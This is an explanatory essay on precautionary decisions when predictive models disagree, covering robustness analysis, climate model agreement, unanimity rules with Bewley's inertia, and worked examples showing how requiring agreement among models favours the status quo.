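# Precautionary decisions when predictive models disagree

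## Predictive models, their disagreements and the precautionary principle

A precautionary decision is a decision to protect people or the environment from a harm that scientists suspect but have not proved. Governments make such decisions about chemicals, medicines, fisheries, floods and the climate. Because the harm lies in the future, officials depend on forecasts. For many serious problems, several research groups produce forecasts from different assumptions, and one group may expect no damage where another expects a catastrophe. Officials can wait until the groups agree, but the suspected cause continues in the meantime, so a habit of waiting could defeat the purpose of precaution. Whether it does, and what could take the place of agreement, are questions for decision theory, the philosophy of science and public policy.

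### What a predictive model is, and how models disagree

A predictive model is a set of equations, a simulation or a structured judgement that forecasts the consequences of an action or of doing nothing. Examples include a toxicologist's curve relating dose to illness, a climate simulation, and a panel of experts who answer the same questions in a fixed format. Predictive models are useful to decision-makers because they estimate the illness, damage or cost that would follow from each measure under consideration.

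The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offered a case in 1997 that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* retells. A lake seems to be dying, and nobody fully understands why. The authorities can add large amounts of iron acetate to the water or do nothing. Some scientists think the iron acetate will save the lake and that the lake will die without it. Others think the lake will recover either way, and still others think it will die either way. All of them accept that the treatment would do some harm to land animals that drink from the lake, but that this harm would be less serious than the death of the lake.

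These scientists disagree about structure, meaning the causes and mechanisms at work. If they all believed in the treatment and differed only over how many tonnes the lake needs, they would share one model and disagree about a parameter, a quantity in the model that they have to estimate. More measurements would narrow that disagreement, and until then a range of tonnages would describe it fairly. Random variation is a third source of uncertainty. Even with the right model and dose, a storm or a hot summer could speed up the recovery or set it back. Long records help statisticians estimate the size of this variation, but no research can eliminate it.

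Structural disagreement is harder to handle because a range of values does not capture it. No change of dose turns a model in which the treatment saves the lake into one in which the lake heals untreated. Structurally different models can also support opposite actions. Iron acetate may be the only way to save the lake under one model, while under another it needlessly harms the animals that drink there. A modeller could build one large model with a switch whose settings reproduce the three opinions, which would make the dispute look like one over a parameter. This would help little, because somebody would still have to say how probable each setting is, and there may be no set of similar lakes from which to count how often each outcome occurs.

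### Deep uncertainty

Decision theorists use the term "risk" when a decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and can attach probabilities to them, as in roulette. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "uncertainty" when the outcomes are known but their probabilities are missing, partial or imprecise, and "ignorance" when some of the possible outcomes are also unknown.

Deep uncertainty exists when the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the right model or the probabilities. It can arise even when no individual expert feels uncertain. Each research group may have a precise model with precise probabilities, but a government that listens to all of them still faces deep uncertainty because it has no accepted way to choose between them.

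A regulator can discard models that conflict with the data, and the models that remain form the plausible set. There is disagreement about how strict this screening should be. The philosopher David Resnik asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, and he allows criteria such as coherence, explanatory power, analogy, precedent and simplicity. On his account, a threat can be plausible even if everyone thinks it almost certainly won't happen, so a plausible set based on his criteria could be large.

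Resnik also separates uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about values, for instance about whether to count losses in money, lives or species. A better model would not settle a dispute about values, so it is useful to distinguish such disputes from disagreement between models, though the two often appear in the same argument.

### The Rio and Wingspread wordings

The precautionary principle is a family of principles holding that scientific uncertainty does not by itself justify postponing protection against serious harm. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) describes the usual view that the principle applies where nobody can assign probabilities or establish an accurate predictive model, but not where scientists can make precise quantitative predictions.

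The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, identifies the *Vorsorgeprinzip* of German environmental policy in the mid-1970s as a precursor to the precautionary principle. He counts variations of the principle in at least fourteen international documents. Most discussion focuses on two wordings.

Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), states are to apply the precautionary approach widely, within their capabilities. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", they are not to use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

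This wording rules out one argument for inaction and little else. When a threat is serious and a cost-effective measure is available, a minister cannot justify waiting on the grounds that the models disagree. The minister can still decline to act because the measure would achieve too little for its price. Principle 15 also does not help anyone choose between a mild measure and a harsh one. Moreover, judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires a forecast, and structurally different models may disagree about it. In Hansson's case, iron acetate is cost-effective only if the scientists who believe in the treatment are right. A government that wanted to wait could therefore stop demanding agreement about the danger and demand agreement about the remedy instead.

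The Wingspread statement came out of a three-day meeting of 32 treaty negotiators, activists, scholars and scientists from the United States, Canada and Europe, held in January 1998 at the Johnson Foundation's headquarters in Wisconsin. Its text, published in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), applies to any activity that threatens health or the environment. Under the statement, precautionary measures should be taken "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully ...", and whoever proposes the activity, not the public, bears the burden of proof. The process must be open, informed and democratic, include the people the decision may affect, and cover the full range of alternatives, "including no action".

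Wingspread is the more demanding text. It has no threshold of serious or irreversible damage and no condition about cost, and it creates a duty to act where Rio only disallows an excuse. Sunstein's quotation of the statement omits the word "fully", so that the causal relationships are "not established" rather than "not fully established". The omission matters because the full wording naturally suggests that some evidence of a causal link exists, whereas the shortened wording could create a duty to act on no evidence at all. Even with "fully" included, a regulator who has one model that forecasts harm and two that forecast none learns only that some measure is due, not how good the lone model has to be or how strong the measure should be.

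### A rule for choosing, a rule for deliberating or a rule about evidence

People disagree about the precautionary principle partly because they use the name for different kinds of rule. As a decision rule, the principle selects among concrete options. The economist Alan Randall gives the general form: when the evidence for a threat passes some standard E, and the threat is graver than some level T, the authorities should respond with a remedy stronger than some level R. What the rule requires depends on how E, T and R are set. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, contrasts two versions. One bans any activity that might possibly lead to irreversible harm, so a single conceivable model would be enough to trigger it. The milder version replaces the activity, if feasible, once there is some scientific evidence of such harm, so it requires a model supported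 by evidence. Other philosophers have borrowed rules from decision theory, some of which compare options by their worst results and others by the largest regret they could cause, and Steel points out that these can recommend different options in the same case.

A procedural rule constrains how people make a choice without determining what they choose. The Rio wording fits this reading well, since it rules out an argument without recommending a policy. Steel includes the idea in his Meta-Precautionary Principle. In his example of arsenic in drinking water, the principle would require a government to avoid decision rules that are "susceptible to paralysis by scientific uncertainty", but would not determine whether to allow 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion. Cost-benefit analysis needs numerical probabilities, so on Steel's account it is unsuitable where none are available. The principle may also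 exclude an agreement requirement, meaning a rule that forbids an action unless a stated number of models support it, at least where the models show no sign of converging.

The precautionary principle can be read as a rule about evidence, one that governs what decision-makers should believe or how much proof they should require before they treat a threat as real. Ordinary science guards most carefully against false positives, which are reports of effects that do not exist. A regulator may have more to fear from a false negative, such as declaring a poisonous substance safe, and several authors take the principle to mean that regulators should accept more false alarms to miss fewer dangers. Toxicologists already do something similar when they divide the exposure level that is acceptable in animal experiments, usually by 100, to set an acceptable dose for people.

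John Harris and Søren Holm have objected that habitually favouring alarming evidence will distort what people believe over time. The objection is a strong one against asking scientists themselves to give alarming evidence extra weight, but it is weaker against the toxicologist's factor of 100. A safety margin is an assumption to act on until better information arrives, and people can use it without believing that it describes the substance correctly.

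The philosopher Martin Peterson's "ecumenical principle" requires a precautionary appraisal to consider all expert views, not only the most prominent. Peterson thinks decision-makers should not merge those views into one probability, since the result would look more exact than the evidence allows. Elkin (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, shares this concern and illustrates it with two equally reliable medical experts, one of whom gives a treatment a 0.3 chance of working and the other 0.9. The average is 0.6, which neither expert believes and which hides how far apart they are. Elkin proposes keeping both numbers, so that the decision-maker's own opinion is the set {0.3, 0.9}. That seems a more accurate record of the dispute, but Elkin acknowledges that it does not settle which treatment to choose.

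The precautionary principle can be read as a rule about evidence, a procedural rule or a decision rule. These readings are compatible, and Steel, for example, treats them as parts of a single principle. When there are several models, the evidence rule governs which ones count as plausible, the procedural rule limits what officials may do with the disagreement among them, and the decision rule determines which option to choose.

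### Two meanings of paralysis

Critics and defenders of precaution both warn of paralysis, but they mean different things by it. Sunstein criticizes a strong form of the precautionary principle, which requires regulating an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. Regulations carry risks of their own, so in his view the principle ends up "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". The problem is in the principle itself, which even a decisive official could not follow. This deadlock can occur without any disagreement between models, because a single model that everyone accepts would also produce it if it forecast some risk from each option.

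Paralysis can also mean a procedure that never reaches a decision, even though no principle rules the options out. Officials commission another study, it fails to settle the dispute, and they commission one more. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) draws twelve lessons from case studies of past hazards. The last is to avoid "paralysis by analysis" by acting once there are reasonable grounds for concern. The agency attributes delay partly to decision-making institutions' tendency to favour the status quo. A unanimity rule, under which a regulator prefers one option to another only if every model in the plausible set ranks it at least as high, can lead to this kind of paralysis.

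The two kinds of paralysis look the same from outside because the status quo continues in both, but they need different remedies. A principle that forbids everything needs rewriting, while a procedure that never ends needs a deadline or a different test for when to stop. A regulator who compares the options and decides on the merits to leave things alone is not paralysed in either sense, even if critics can see no difference.

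### An example with three options and three models

A small table of invented losses for a hypothetical hazard lets us compare decision rules on equal terms. A regulator can do nothing (N), take a moderate measure (M) or take a strict measure (S). The plausible set contains three structurally different models, A, B and C. Each entry is the total loss a model forecasts for an option, and lower is better.

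| Option | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| N: do nothing | 0 | 60 | 200 |
| M: moderate measure | 20 | 30 | 100 |
| S: strict measure | 50 | 55 | 60 |

The total loss is the cost of a measure plus the harm that remains after it. Under model A, doing nothing causes no loss, so there is no harm to prevent, and the losses of 20 for the moderate measure (M) and 50 for the strict one (S) are the costs of the measures. If the measures cost the same under the other two models, subtracting those costs from the total losses gives the remaining harm. Under model B, the harm is 60 with no measure, 10 with M and 5 with S. Under model C, it is 200, 80 and 10. The moderate measure therefore removes most of the harm under model B, and the strict one adds little. Under model C, the moderate measure still leaves more harm than there would be under model B with no measure at all.

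The table simplifies in two ways. Each entry is an average over random variation, and all the losses are measured on a single scale, as if everyone agreed about values and disagreed only about facts. The table keeps the structural disagreement between the models. The option with the lowest loss is N under model A, M under model B and S under model C. A regulator who wants all three models to favour the same option will have to wait until new research overturns or revises at least two of them.

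## What agreement between different models shows

Requiring models to agree before acting can be worth the delay only if their agreement is good evidence. Two witnesses who tell the same story are convincing if they have never met, but much less so if one heard it from the other. Philosophers and scientists have argued since the 1960s about which of these cases agreeing models resemble.

### Levins's robust theorems

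*The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) makes the classic case for agreement between models. Levins, an ecologist, thought a faithful model of a living population might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Biologists therefore have to simplify, and every simplification is false in some respect. When a simplified model yields an interesting result, they can't tell immediately whether it comes from the biology or from the simplification.

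Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all give a similar result, that result is unlikely to come from any one of the simplifications. He called such a result a robust theorem and summed up the idea as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", a phrase philosophers still quote.

Levins's example of a robust theorem is that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. One of his models has only two habitats, and another has a continuous range of environments and a fixed total of fitness that the species can spread across them. Both models ignore inheritance and assume that populations move towards whatever would suit them best, so he added a third with a simple genetic system. All three supported the theorem.

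Levins also gave an example of a result that is not robust, which is more instructive for a regulator. The result is that species with a high natural growth rate have smaller average populations. It follows from a standard equation for population growth, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, where x is the size of the population, r its growth rate and K the number that the environment can support. Another biologist, Leigh, had derived the same result from a very different model, with many predators and prey and no K. Levins traced the agreement to a feature shared by both models, in which a high r makes a population recover faster when it is small and also crash faster when it is too large. Nobody had meant r to represent the speed of a crash, and real populations may not behave that way.

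The result is also easy to reverse. Suppose outside predators remove a fraction p of the population, adding −px to the equation. The population then settles where r(K − x)/K = p, or x = K(1 − p/r). With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, a growth rate of 0.2 gives a population of 500 and a growth rate of 0.5 gives 800, so faster breeding now means more animals. The two dissimilar models had agreed because they shared an assumption, and a regulator who only counted models would have missed the shared assumption.

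### Can false models confirm anything?

The biologist Orzack and the philosopher Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, raised the best-known objection to treating agreement between models as evidence. If at least one model in a group is true, then whatever all of them imply is true. But if every model is false, or nobody knows whether any is true, their shared implication could easily be false. The philosopher Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, extends the objection by pointing out that modellers look for agreement because all their models are idealised, so the method would fail in the one situation where they need it. Orzack and Sober also complained that comparing models involves no data, and they doubted that anyone could confirm a claim about nature without observing nature.

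In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) rejected the division of models into true and false. Most useful models are partly true. Let C be the core that all the models share, and let V1, V2 and so on be the parts that vary. If C together with each of the variable parts implies a result R, then C implies R whenever any of those parts holds. If the list covers every admissible alternative, C alone implies R. If it covers only a wide range of them, modellers can still be fairly confident that C usually leads to R. They use observations to choose the core and the plausible variations, and again to test the predictions.

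The reply works, but it changes what robustness is supposed to establish. Agreement now supports the link between the core and the result, but not the core itself. The core needs its own evidence, because if it is wrong, many variations on it may agree on the same wrong result.

Weisberg illustrates the link with models of predators and prey. In the simplest model, the long-run ratio of predators to prey is rb/m, where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators and b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m. With invented values of r = 0.5, b = 0.2 and m = 0.1, the ratio is 1. If spraying lowers r to 0.4 and raises m to 0.2, the ratio falls to 0.4, so the prey gain relative to their predators. A farmer whose pest is the prey species could make the problem worse by spraying.

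Other predictions of this model, such as endless regular cycles in both populations, disappear once the modeller limits how many prey the environment can support. The pesticide result remains, even if the modeller also assumes that a predator can catch only so many prey. Weisberg then looks for the structure that produces this result. He concludes that, other things being equal, a general pesticide will favour the prey if the growth rate of the prey mostly controls the number of predators and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey. He thinks the conditional theorems that robustness analysis uncovers are likely to be true, but he does not regard the analysis by itself as a way of confirming hypotheses. Anyone applying this theorem to a particular orchard still has to find out whether the insects there meet its condition.

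### Agreement among climate models

Climate science is the main test of these ideas because it has many large models and governments rely on them. A global climate model solves the equations of physics on a grid whose cells are typically 100 to 300 kilometres wide. Research groups use different approximations for clouds and other processes too small for the grid to represent.

Climate scientists often treat agreement between models as a reason for confidence. *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (Lloyd, 2014) cites a survey by Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton that found 118 articles in six leading climate journals since 1990 whose authors did so. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the international body that summarises climate research, noted in 2007 that models were "unanimous" in predicting substantial warming as greenhouse gases increase, and that the size of the warming was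 consistent with estimates from observations and from reconstructions of past climates.

In *When Climate Models Agree*, Wendy Parker (2011) considered whether agreement between different models on a prediction about the future could show that the prediction is likely to be true, justify much greater confidence in it, or make the evidence for it more secure.

If at least one model in a group were probably right about a prediction, agreement among the models would show that the prediction is probably true. This is the favourable case in Orzack and Sober's argument, with probability in place of certainty. But the existing climate models are the ones research centres happened to build, and nobody chose them to cover the plausible ways of representing the climate. A good record on the past century gives some reason to trust a model, but less reason to trust its predictions for a world with much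 more greenhouse gas in the air.

Agreement between models should raise confidence in a prediction if they are more likely to agree on it when it is true than when it is false. How much it should raise confidence depends on whether the models err independently. Suppose each of three models forecasts serious harm with probability 0.8 if a hazard is real and 0.2 if it is not, and a regulator initially gives the hazard a 10 per cent chance of being real. If the models err independently and all three forecast harm, the regulator's estimate should rise to about 88 per cent. If the three are copies of one model, it should rise only to about 31 per cent, the same as after a single forecast of harm.

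Evidence is more secure when the conclusion would still be supported if some assumption behind it turned out to be false. Models that reach the same conclusion from different assumptions can provide this security, but only for the assumptions that differ.

Parker concluded that none of these arguments succeeds for the climate models of the time. Their agreement on an interesting prediction does not imply that the prediction is likely to be true or that scientists should be significantly more confident in it. Her conclusion concerns what agreement adds, so it is no reason to doubt that greenhouse gases warm the planet, which physical theory and measurement also support.

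The philosopher Corey Dethier largely accepts her conclusion but attributes the problem to agreement as a measure, not to the models. He argues that agreement is a poor guide when the hypotheses are compatible with one another, as overlapping ranges are. If ten models all forecast warming of 3.8 or 3.9 degrees, they agree that warming will lie between 2 and 4 degrees. Yet a small shared error could put the truth outside that range, and a count of ten out of ten doesn't show how close the forecasts are to its upper limit. Dethier thinks agreement is more trustworthy when the hypotheses exclude each other. They do when a regulator asks whether exposure will exceed a legal limit, but the regulator would still learn more from the models' individual forecasts than from a count of how many predict that it will.

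Lloyd defends robustness as a form of confirmation, but she requires more than agreement between models. Her models share a "causal core", in this case the equations for how greenhouse gases absorb and emit energy. In her main example, research groups used 14 models in 58 simulations of the twentieth century. All the available models that included greenhouse gases as a cause produced a rise in global temperature late in the century, as happened in reality. Scientists also had separate evidence for many of the assumptions that varied between the models, such as measurements of how water vapour behaves in clouds. The models' match with the temperature record and the varied evidence for their assumptions together give reason to believe in the core.

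Lloyd distinguishes this from the reasoning that the physicist Jean Perrin made famous. Perrin used thirteen independent methods to estimate Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, and the results were too close to be a plausible coincidence. Lloyd accepts that many climate models are variants of one another and usually cannot support such an argument.

Lloyd and Parker disagree less than they seem to, because Parker asks about predictions while Lloyd asks what caused warming that has already happened, and a model can be good for one purpose and bad for the other. Lloyd gives the example of measles. Exposure to the virus explains every case but predicts illness badly, because only some of the people exposed fall ill. Even so, a health officer who knew only the cause would have a good reason to isolate patients, so knowing a cause can justify a precaution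 long before anyone can forecast the size of the damage.

Matching the historical record is also limited evidence about that size. The climate scientist Reto Knutti argued in 2008 that models could match twentieth-century warming for different reasons. Models that warm strongly in response to greenhouse gases tended to include strong cooling from particulate pollution, which offset the warming. If pollution falls while greenhouse gases accumulate, the forecasts of models that matched the same past will diverge. Lloyd's case that greenhouse gases are a cause remains mostly intact, since all the models reproduce the warming only when they include those gases, but Knutti's argument weakens any inference from a shared fit with the past to a shared forecast.

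### Shared code and shared errors

Research centres borrow climate model code from one another, and a new model often begins as a copy of an old one. *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2023) traced the ancestry of 167 models through the published literature and identified 12 main families. Models in the same family often had similar climate properties.

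A simple formula gives an idea of how much information such dependence destroys. Suppose n models forecast the same quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two models have the same correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they are identical. If each error has variance v, the error of the average forecast has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m fully independent models would have an error variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that would be as informative as the n dependent ones:

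effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 30 models with r = 0.5, the effective number is 30/15.5, or about 1.9. Adding more models of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

| Error correlation r | 3 models | 30 models | Limit for any number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 30 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

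The limit exists because averaging removes only the errors that differ between models, so any error they share remains no matter how many models are averaged.

Real correlations are unequal, and researchers have to estimate them from models' errors about the past. Pennell and Reichler (2011), in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models*, compared how well 24 models reproduced the climate of the twentieth century. Depending on the method, the 24 were equivalent to between 7.5 and 9 independent models. Models from the same centre accounted for only part of this reduction, because the whole group shared similarities. In the simple formula, a correlation of about 0.09 reduces 24 models to the equivalent of eight, so a count of models can mislead even when they are not near-copies.

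More recent work tries to correct for dependence between models by weighting them. *Reduced Global Warming from CMIP6 Projections When Weighting Models by Performance and Independence* (Brunner and colleagues, 2020) gave 33 models more weight the better they matched observations and less weight the more they resembled other models. Under a high-emissions scenario, weighting reduced the average forecast of warming by the end of the century from 4.1 to 3.7 degrees, because some of the models with the most warming fitted the observations poorly. Kuma and colleagues proposed weighting by family and ancestry instead, so that a large family does not dominate the result just because it is large. Both methods can stop near-duplicates from counting twice, but they cannot remove an error that every model shares, because such an error does not show up as a difference between models.

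A rule that counts agreeing models without considering how they are related is easiest to satisfy with closely related models. These models agree readily, but their agreement gives the regulator little information. Agreement between models built on different principles would be much better evidence, but it is less common.

### What disagreement shows

Some forecasts differ because they rest on different assumptions or answer different questions. A climate forecast depends on assumptions about future emissions, so one group may forecast 2 degrees of warming and another 4 because the first assumed large cuts. Running both models on the same emissions might remove most of the difference. Models can also be built for different purposes. Levins observed that fishery biologists often build models to make precise short-term predictions about one population, whereas his own models sacrificed precision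 to find general tendencies. Forecasts of a good catch next year and of long-term decline can both be correct.

Disagreement can also mean that one of the models is poor, or poor for the question at hand. Levins gave the example of models in which the environment varies purely at random. They were suitable for asking whether a changing environment can reduce genetic variety, but useless for asking whether natural selection helps a population keep up with its environment, because random changes contain no pattern to keep up with. Evidence of this kind is a good reason to discard a model, and a much better one than the fact that other models outnumber it. For example, if nine models agree and a tenth does not, and the errors of the nine have a correlation of 0.5, their combined forecast is only about as informative as that of 1.8 independent models.

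When models answer the same question and pass the same tests but still disagree, the disagreement probably reflects a real gap in knowledge and can help researchers find it. For example, if forecasts diverge mainly where models represent clouds differently, researchers have a reason to study clouds. The spread of the forecasts may still understate the uncertainty, since there may be plausible models that nobody has built.

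In the example with three options and three models, the regulator could first check whether model A forecasts no harm only because it stops after ten years while the others cover a century. If A covers the same period but fails tests that B and C pass, the regulator can drop it. B and C both rank doing nothing last, but they rank different measures first. If A passes, the disagreement is real, and commissioning ten more variants of B would not resolve it.

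## How requiring unanimity favours the status quo

A regulator who has checked the models and found a real disagreement still has to decide what to do. A unanimity rule usually leaves the status quo in place, although it looks neutral because it applies the same test to every pair of options.

### What the rule can rank

The expected utility of an option is the average value of its possible results, weighted by how probable a model makes them. Write E_m(f) for the expected utility of option f under model m. The unanimity rule ranks f at least as high as g if and only if

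E_m(f) ≥ E_m(g) for every model m in the plausible set.

If we use losses instead of utilities, the inequality reverses, so the loss from f must be no greater than the loss from g under every model.

The economist Truman Bewley gave the classic analysis of this kind of ranking in *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), first circulated in 1986. Standard theories of choice assume completeness, meaning that for any two options, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Bewley dropped this assumption and kept nearly all the others. He showed that someone who satisfies the remaining assumptions acts as if they held a set of probability distributions and preferred one option to another only if its expected value is higher under every distribution in the set. The ranking is complete only if the set has a single member. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior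 Model* (2010), Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues proved a similar result for the version of the rule that requires expected value to be at least as high, rather than strictly higher, under every distribution.

The example with three options and three models shows how large the gaps in such a ranking can be. Each entry below gives the better option in a pair and the size of its advantage.

| Comparison | Model A | Model B | Model C |
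|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (N) or moderate measure (M) | N by 20 | M by 30 | M by 100 |
| Do nothing (N) or strict measure (S) | N by 50 | S by 5 | S by 140 |
| Moderate measure (M) or strict measure (S) | M by 30 | M by 25 | S by 40 |

The rule ranks a pair of options only if the same option does better under every model in that pair's row, and no option does. The sizes of the advantages make no difference. If the moderate measure wasted only 1 unit under model A instead of 20, the rule would still not rank it above doing nothing, even though it would prevent 100 units of loss under model C.

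The rule can still reject some bad options. Suppose a fourth option costs slightly more than the moderate measure and prevents less harm, with losses of 25, 40 and 120 under the three models. The moderate measure has lower losses under all three, so the regulator can discard the fourth option without deciding which model is right.

The economist Elizabeth Baldwin (2018), in *Choosing in the Dark*, applied this kind of ranking to climate policy. She let values vary as well as forecasts, because experts also disagree about how to weigh present against future people and rich countries against poor ones. She found that the ranking "rules out some acts, but it leaves many on the table". Under mild mathematical assumptions, if an option is not best under any plausible combination of forecasts and values, some other option is better under all of them. In the example, doing nothing, the moderate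 measure and the strict measure are each best under one model, so the ranking rules out none of them.

### Why inaction needs a second assumption

The incomplete ranking doesn't compare doing nothing with the moderate measure, so a regulator who adopts the measure breaks the rule no more than one who waits. Bewley wrote that, without something further, choices between options a person cannot compare would be arbitrary.

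Bewley therefore added an assumption of inertia, under which a person stays with the status quo unless an alternative is better under every distribution. He said that rationality does not require inertia, which he called "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality". It would be equally rational to choose an option that the person cannot compare with the status quo.

In the example, the regulator is bound to do nothing only if the ranking is incomplete and there is inertia. If the ranking is incomplete but there is no inertia, the regulator may choose any of the three options, perhaps by a vote. If there is inertia but only model B is plausible, the ranking is complete and the regulator adopts the moderate measure, because it beats doing nothing under that model. If all three models are plausible and there is inertia, no option beats doing nothing (N) under every model, so N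 continues by default.

The starting point determines the outcome here. If the strict measure were already in force, the same table and two assumptions would keep it there, because neither of the other options beats it under all three models. In one of his versions of inertia, Bewley also defines the starting point as what the person planned to do before a new option appeared. On that definition, if a government has passed a law that tightens a pollution limit every year, the yearly tightening is the status quo, and an opponent would need all the models to favour stopping it.

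Bewley offers some reasons to accept inertia. Someone who chooses haphazardly between options they cannot compare might swap A for B, B for C and C for A, paying a small fee each time, and end up with A again and less money. Inertia prevents this because each swap has to be an improvement under every distribution. A regulator who moved between the three options whenever a new panel of experts met could impose similar costs on everyone who had to comply. But Bewley points out that people can also avoid such losses if they foresee the sequence of offers and follow a plan that no other plan beats under every distribution. A regulator could therefore get much of the same protection by planning ahead, without favouring the status quo.

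He also has an example in which inertia leaves a person who failed to plan worse off. Someone will earn either 3 or 5 in a later period and puts the chance of the low income between 1/6 and 1/3. They borrow 2 to spend now, which is the best amount if the chance is 1/3. Insurance then unexpectedly becomes available, and giving up one unit of the high income buys two extra units of the low one. Buying a little is worthwhile if the chance is 1/3 but not if it is 1/6, so a person with inertia declines. If they had allowed for this possibility from the start, they could have borrowed slightly more and planned to buy a little insurance if it appeared. That plan would have been better at every probability in the range. This matters to a regulator because a measure can fail the unanimity test as a late addition but pass it as part of an earlier plan.

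Bewley's main aim was to show that such behaviour is rational for individuals, such as investors who avoid ventures that are hard to assess. He left it to experiments to establish whether people behave this way, and *Revealed Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2016) reports some evidence that they have incomplete preferences. None of this amounts to advice for regulators, because rejecting a measure against a hazard leaves the hazard in place, whereas an investor who turns down an uncertain venture keeps the money.

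### How each model gets a veto

Each model in the plausible set adds a condition that an option has to meet. Adding a model can therefore remove unanimous preferences but cannot create one, unless two options are exactly equal under every existing model and the new model favours one of them. Gilboa and colleagues give the general result that enlarging the set of distributions can only shrink the list of pairs that the rule ranks.

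Suppose the regulator in the example begins with only models B and C. The rule then ranks both the moderate and the strict measure above doing nothing, so it clearly supports taking one of them, though it does not determine which. If a research group publishes model A and the regulator accepts it as plausible, the rule no longer ranks either measure above doing nothing, and the status quo continues even though the forecasts from models B and C have not changed.

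Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, describe requiring unanimity as giving each expert a veto. They give the example of a prime minister asking epidemiologists whether to impose a lockdown during the 2020 coronavirus outbreak or let the population acquire immunity through infection. If one expert ranks the policies differently from the rest, there is no unanimous preference, however many experts agree with each other.

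If two models both rank M above N, so does any model whose probabilities are an average of theirs, because its forecast losses are averages too. Adding a model can therefore break a unanimous preference only if the new model lies outside the range of the existing ones. Whether a change is blocked then depends on the most extreme models that the regulator still accepts as plausible.

Waiting for more information may not remove the veto either. In a 2021 presentation of the same work, Bastianello and colleagues use an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or green, with between 15 and 45 blue. One bet pays out if the ball drawn is red or green, and another pays out if it is blue or green. The red-or-green bet wins with a probability between 1/2 and 5/6, depending on the number of blue balls, and the blue-or-green bet wins with probability 2/3, so experts with different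 estimates can disagree about which is better. If they learn that the ball is not green, the red-or-green bet wins with a probability between 2/5 and 2/3 and the blue-or-green bet with a probability between 1/3 and 3/5, so they can still disagree. If they learn that the ball is green, both bets win, so they have no reason to prefer either one.

Research on a hazard can also make unanimity harder to reach, because it produces new models as well as refuting some existing ones. If plausible models appear faster than researchers can eliminate them, each round of study takes the regulator further from a decision.

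### Agreement as an alarm

We can also judge a unanimity rule by how often it misses real hazards and how often it prompts needless action. Suppose each of five models either flags a hazard or does not. Each model flags the hazard with probability 0.8 if it is real and 0.1 if it is not. The models err independently, and the regulator acts when at least k of them flag the hazard.

All five detect a real danger with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. For lower thresholds, the probability of detection is the sum, for every j from k to 5, of

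C(5, j) × 0.8^j × 0.2^(5 − j),

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j models out of five. The probability of a false alarm has the same form, with 0.1 and 0.9 in place of 0.8 and 0.2.

To compare the thresholds, suppose the regulator faces 1,000 hazards, of which 100 are dangerous, and that a missed danger causes a loss of 10 units and a false alarm a loss of 1. The last column of the table shows the results if the models share half of their errors, in a sense explained below.

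| Alarms required | Real dangers detected | False alarms among harmless cases | Cost, independent errors | Cost, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.001% | 672 | 481 |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 0.05% | 263 | 277 |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.9% | 66 | 178 |
| 2 of 5 | 99% | 8% | 80 | 185 |
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 41% | 369 | 329 |

The regulator's loss is lowest when it acts on alarms from at least three of the five models. Requiring all five to agree makes the loss about ten times as large, nearly all of it from the 67 dangers that the regulator misses. A regulator who consulted one model and acted on its alarms would miss 20 dangers and raise 90 false alarms, for a loss of 290. Adding four models of the same quality under a unanimity rule more than doubles that loss.

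The best threshold is three alarms, which follows from Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. When a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, acting is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The odds of danger start at 1 to 9. Each alarm multiplies them by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and each silence multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Two alarms and three silences give a probability of about 7 per cent, which is just too low to justify acting, and three alarms and two silences give about 74 per cent.

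These numbers are invented, and under deep uncertainty nobody would know the error rates. But the case against requiring all five alarms does not depend on exactly how bad each kind of error is. With these error rates and a 10 per cent chance of danger, four alarms and one silence already make the danger 99 per cent probable. Waiting for the fifth alarm is better only if a false alarm is at least 100 times as bad as a miss. Acting on a single alarm is best only if a miss is more than about 460 times as bad as a false alarm. Three alarms remains the best threshold if a miss is between about a third as bad and about 13 times as bad as a false alarm.

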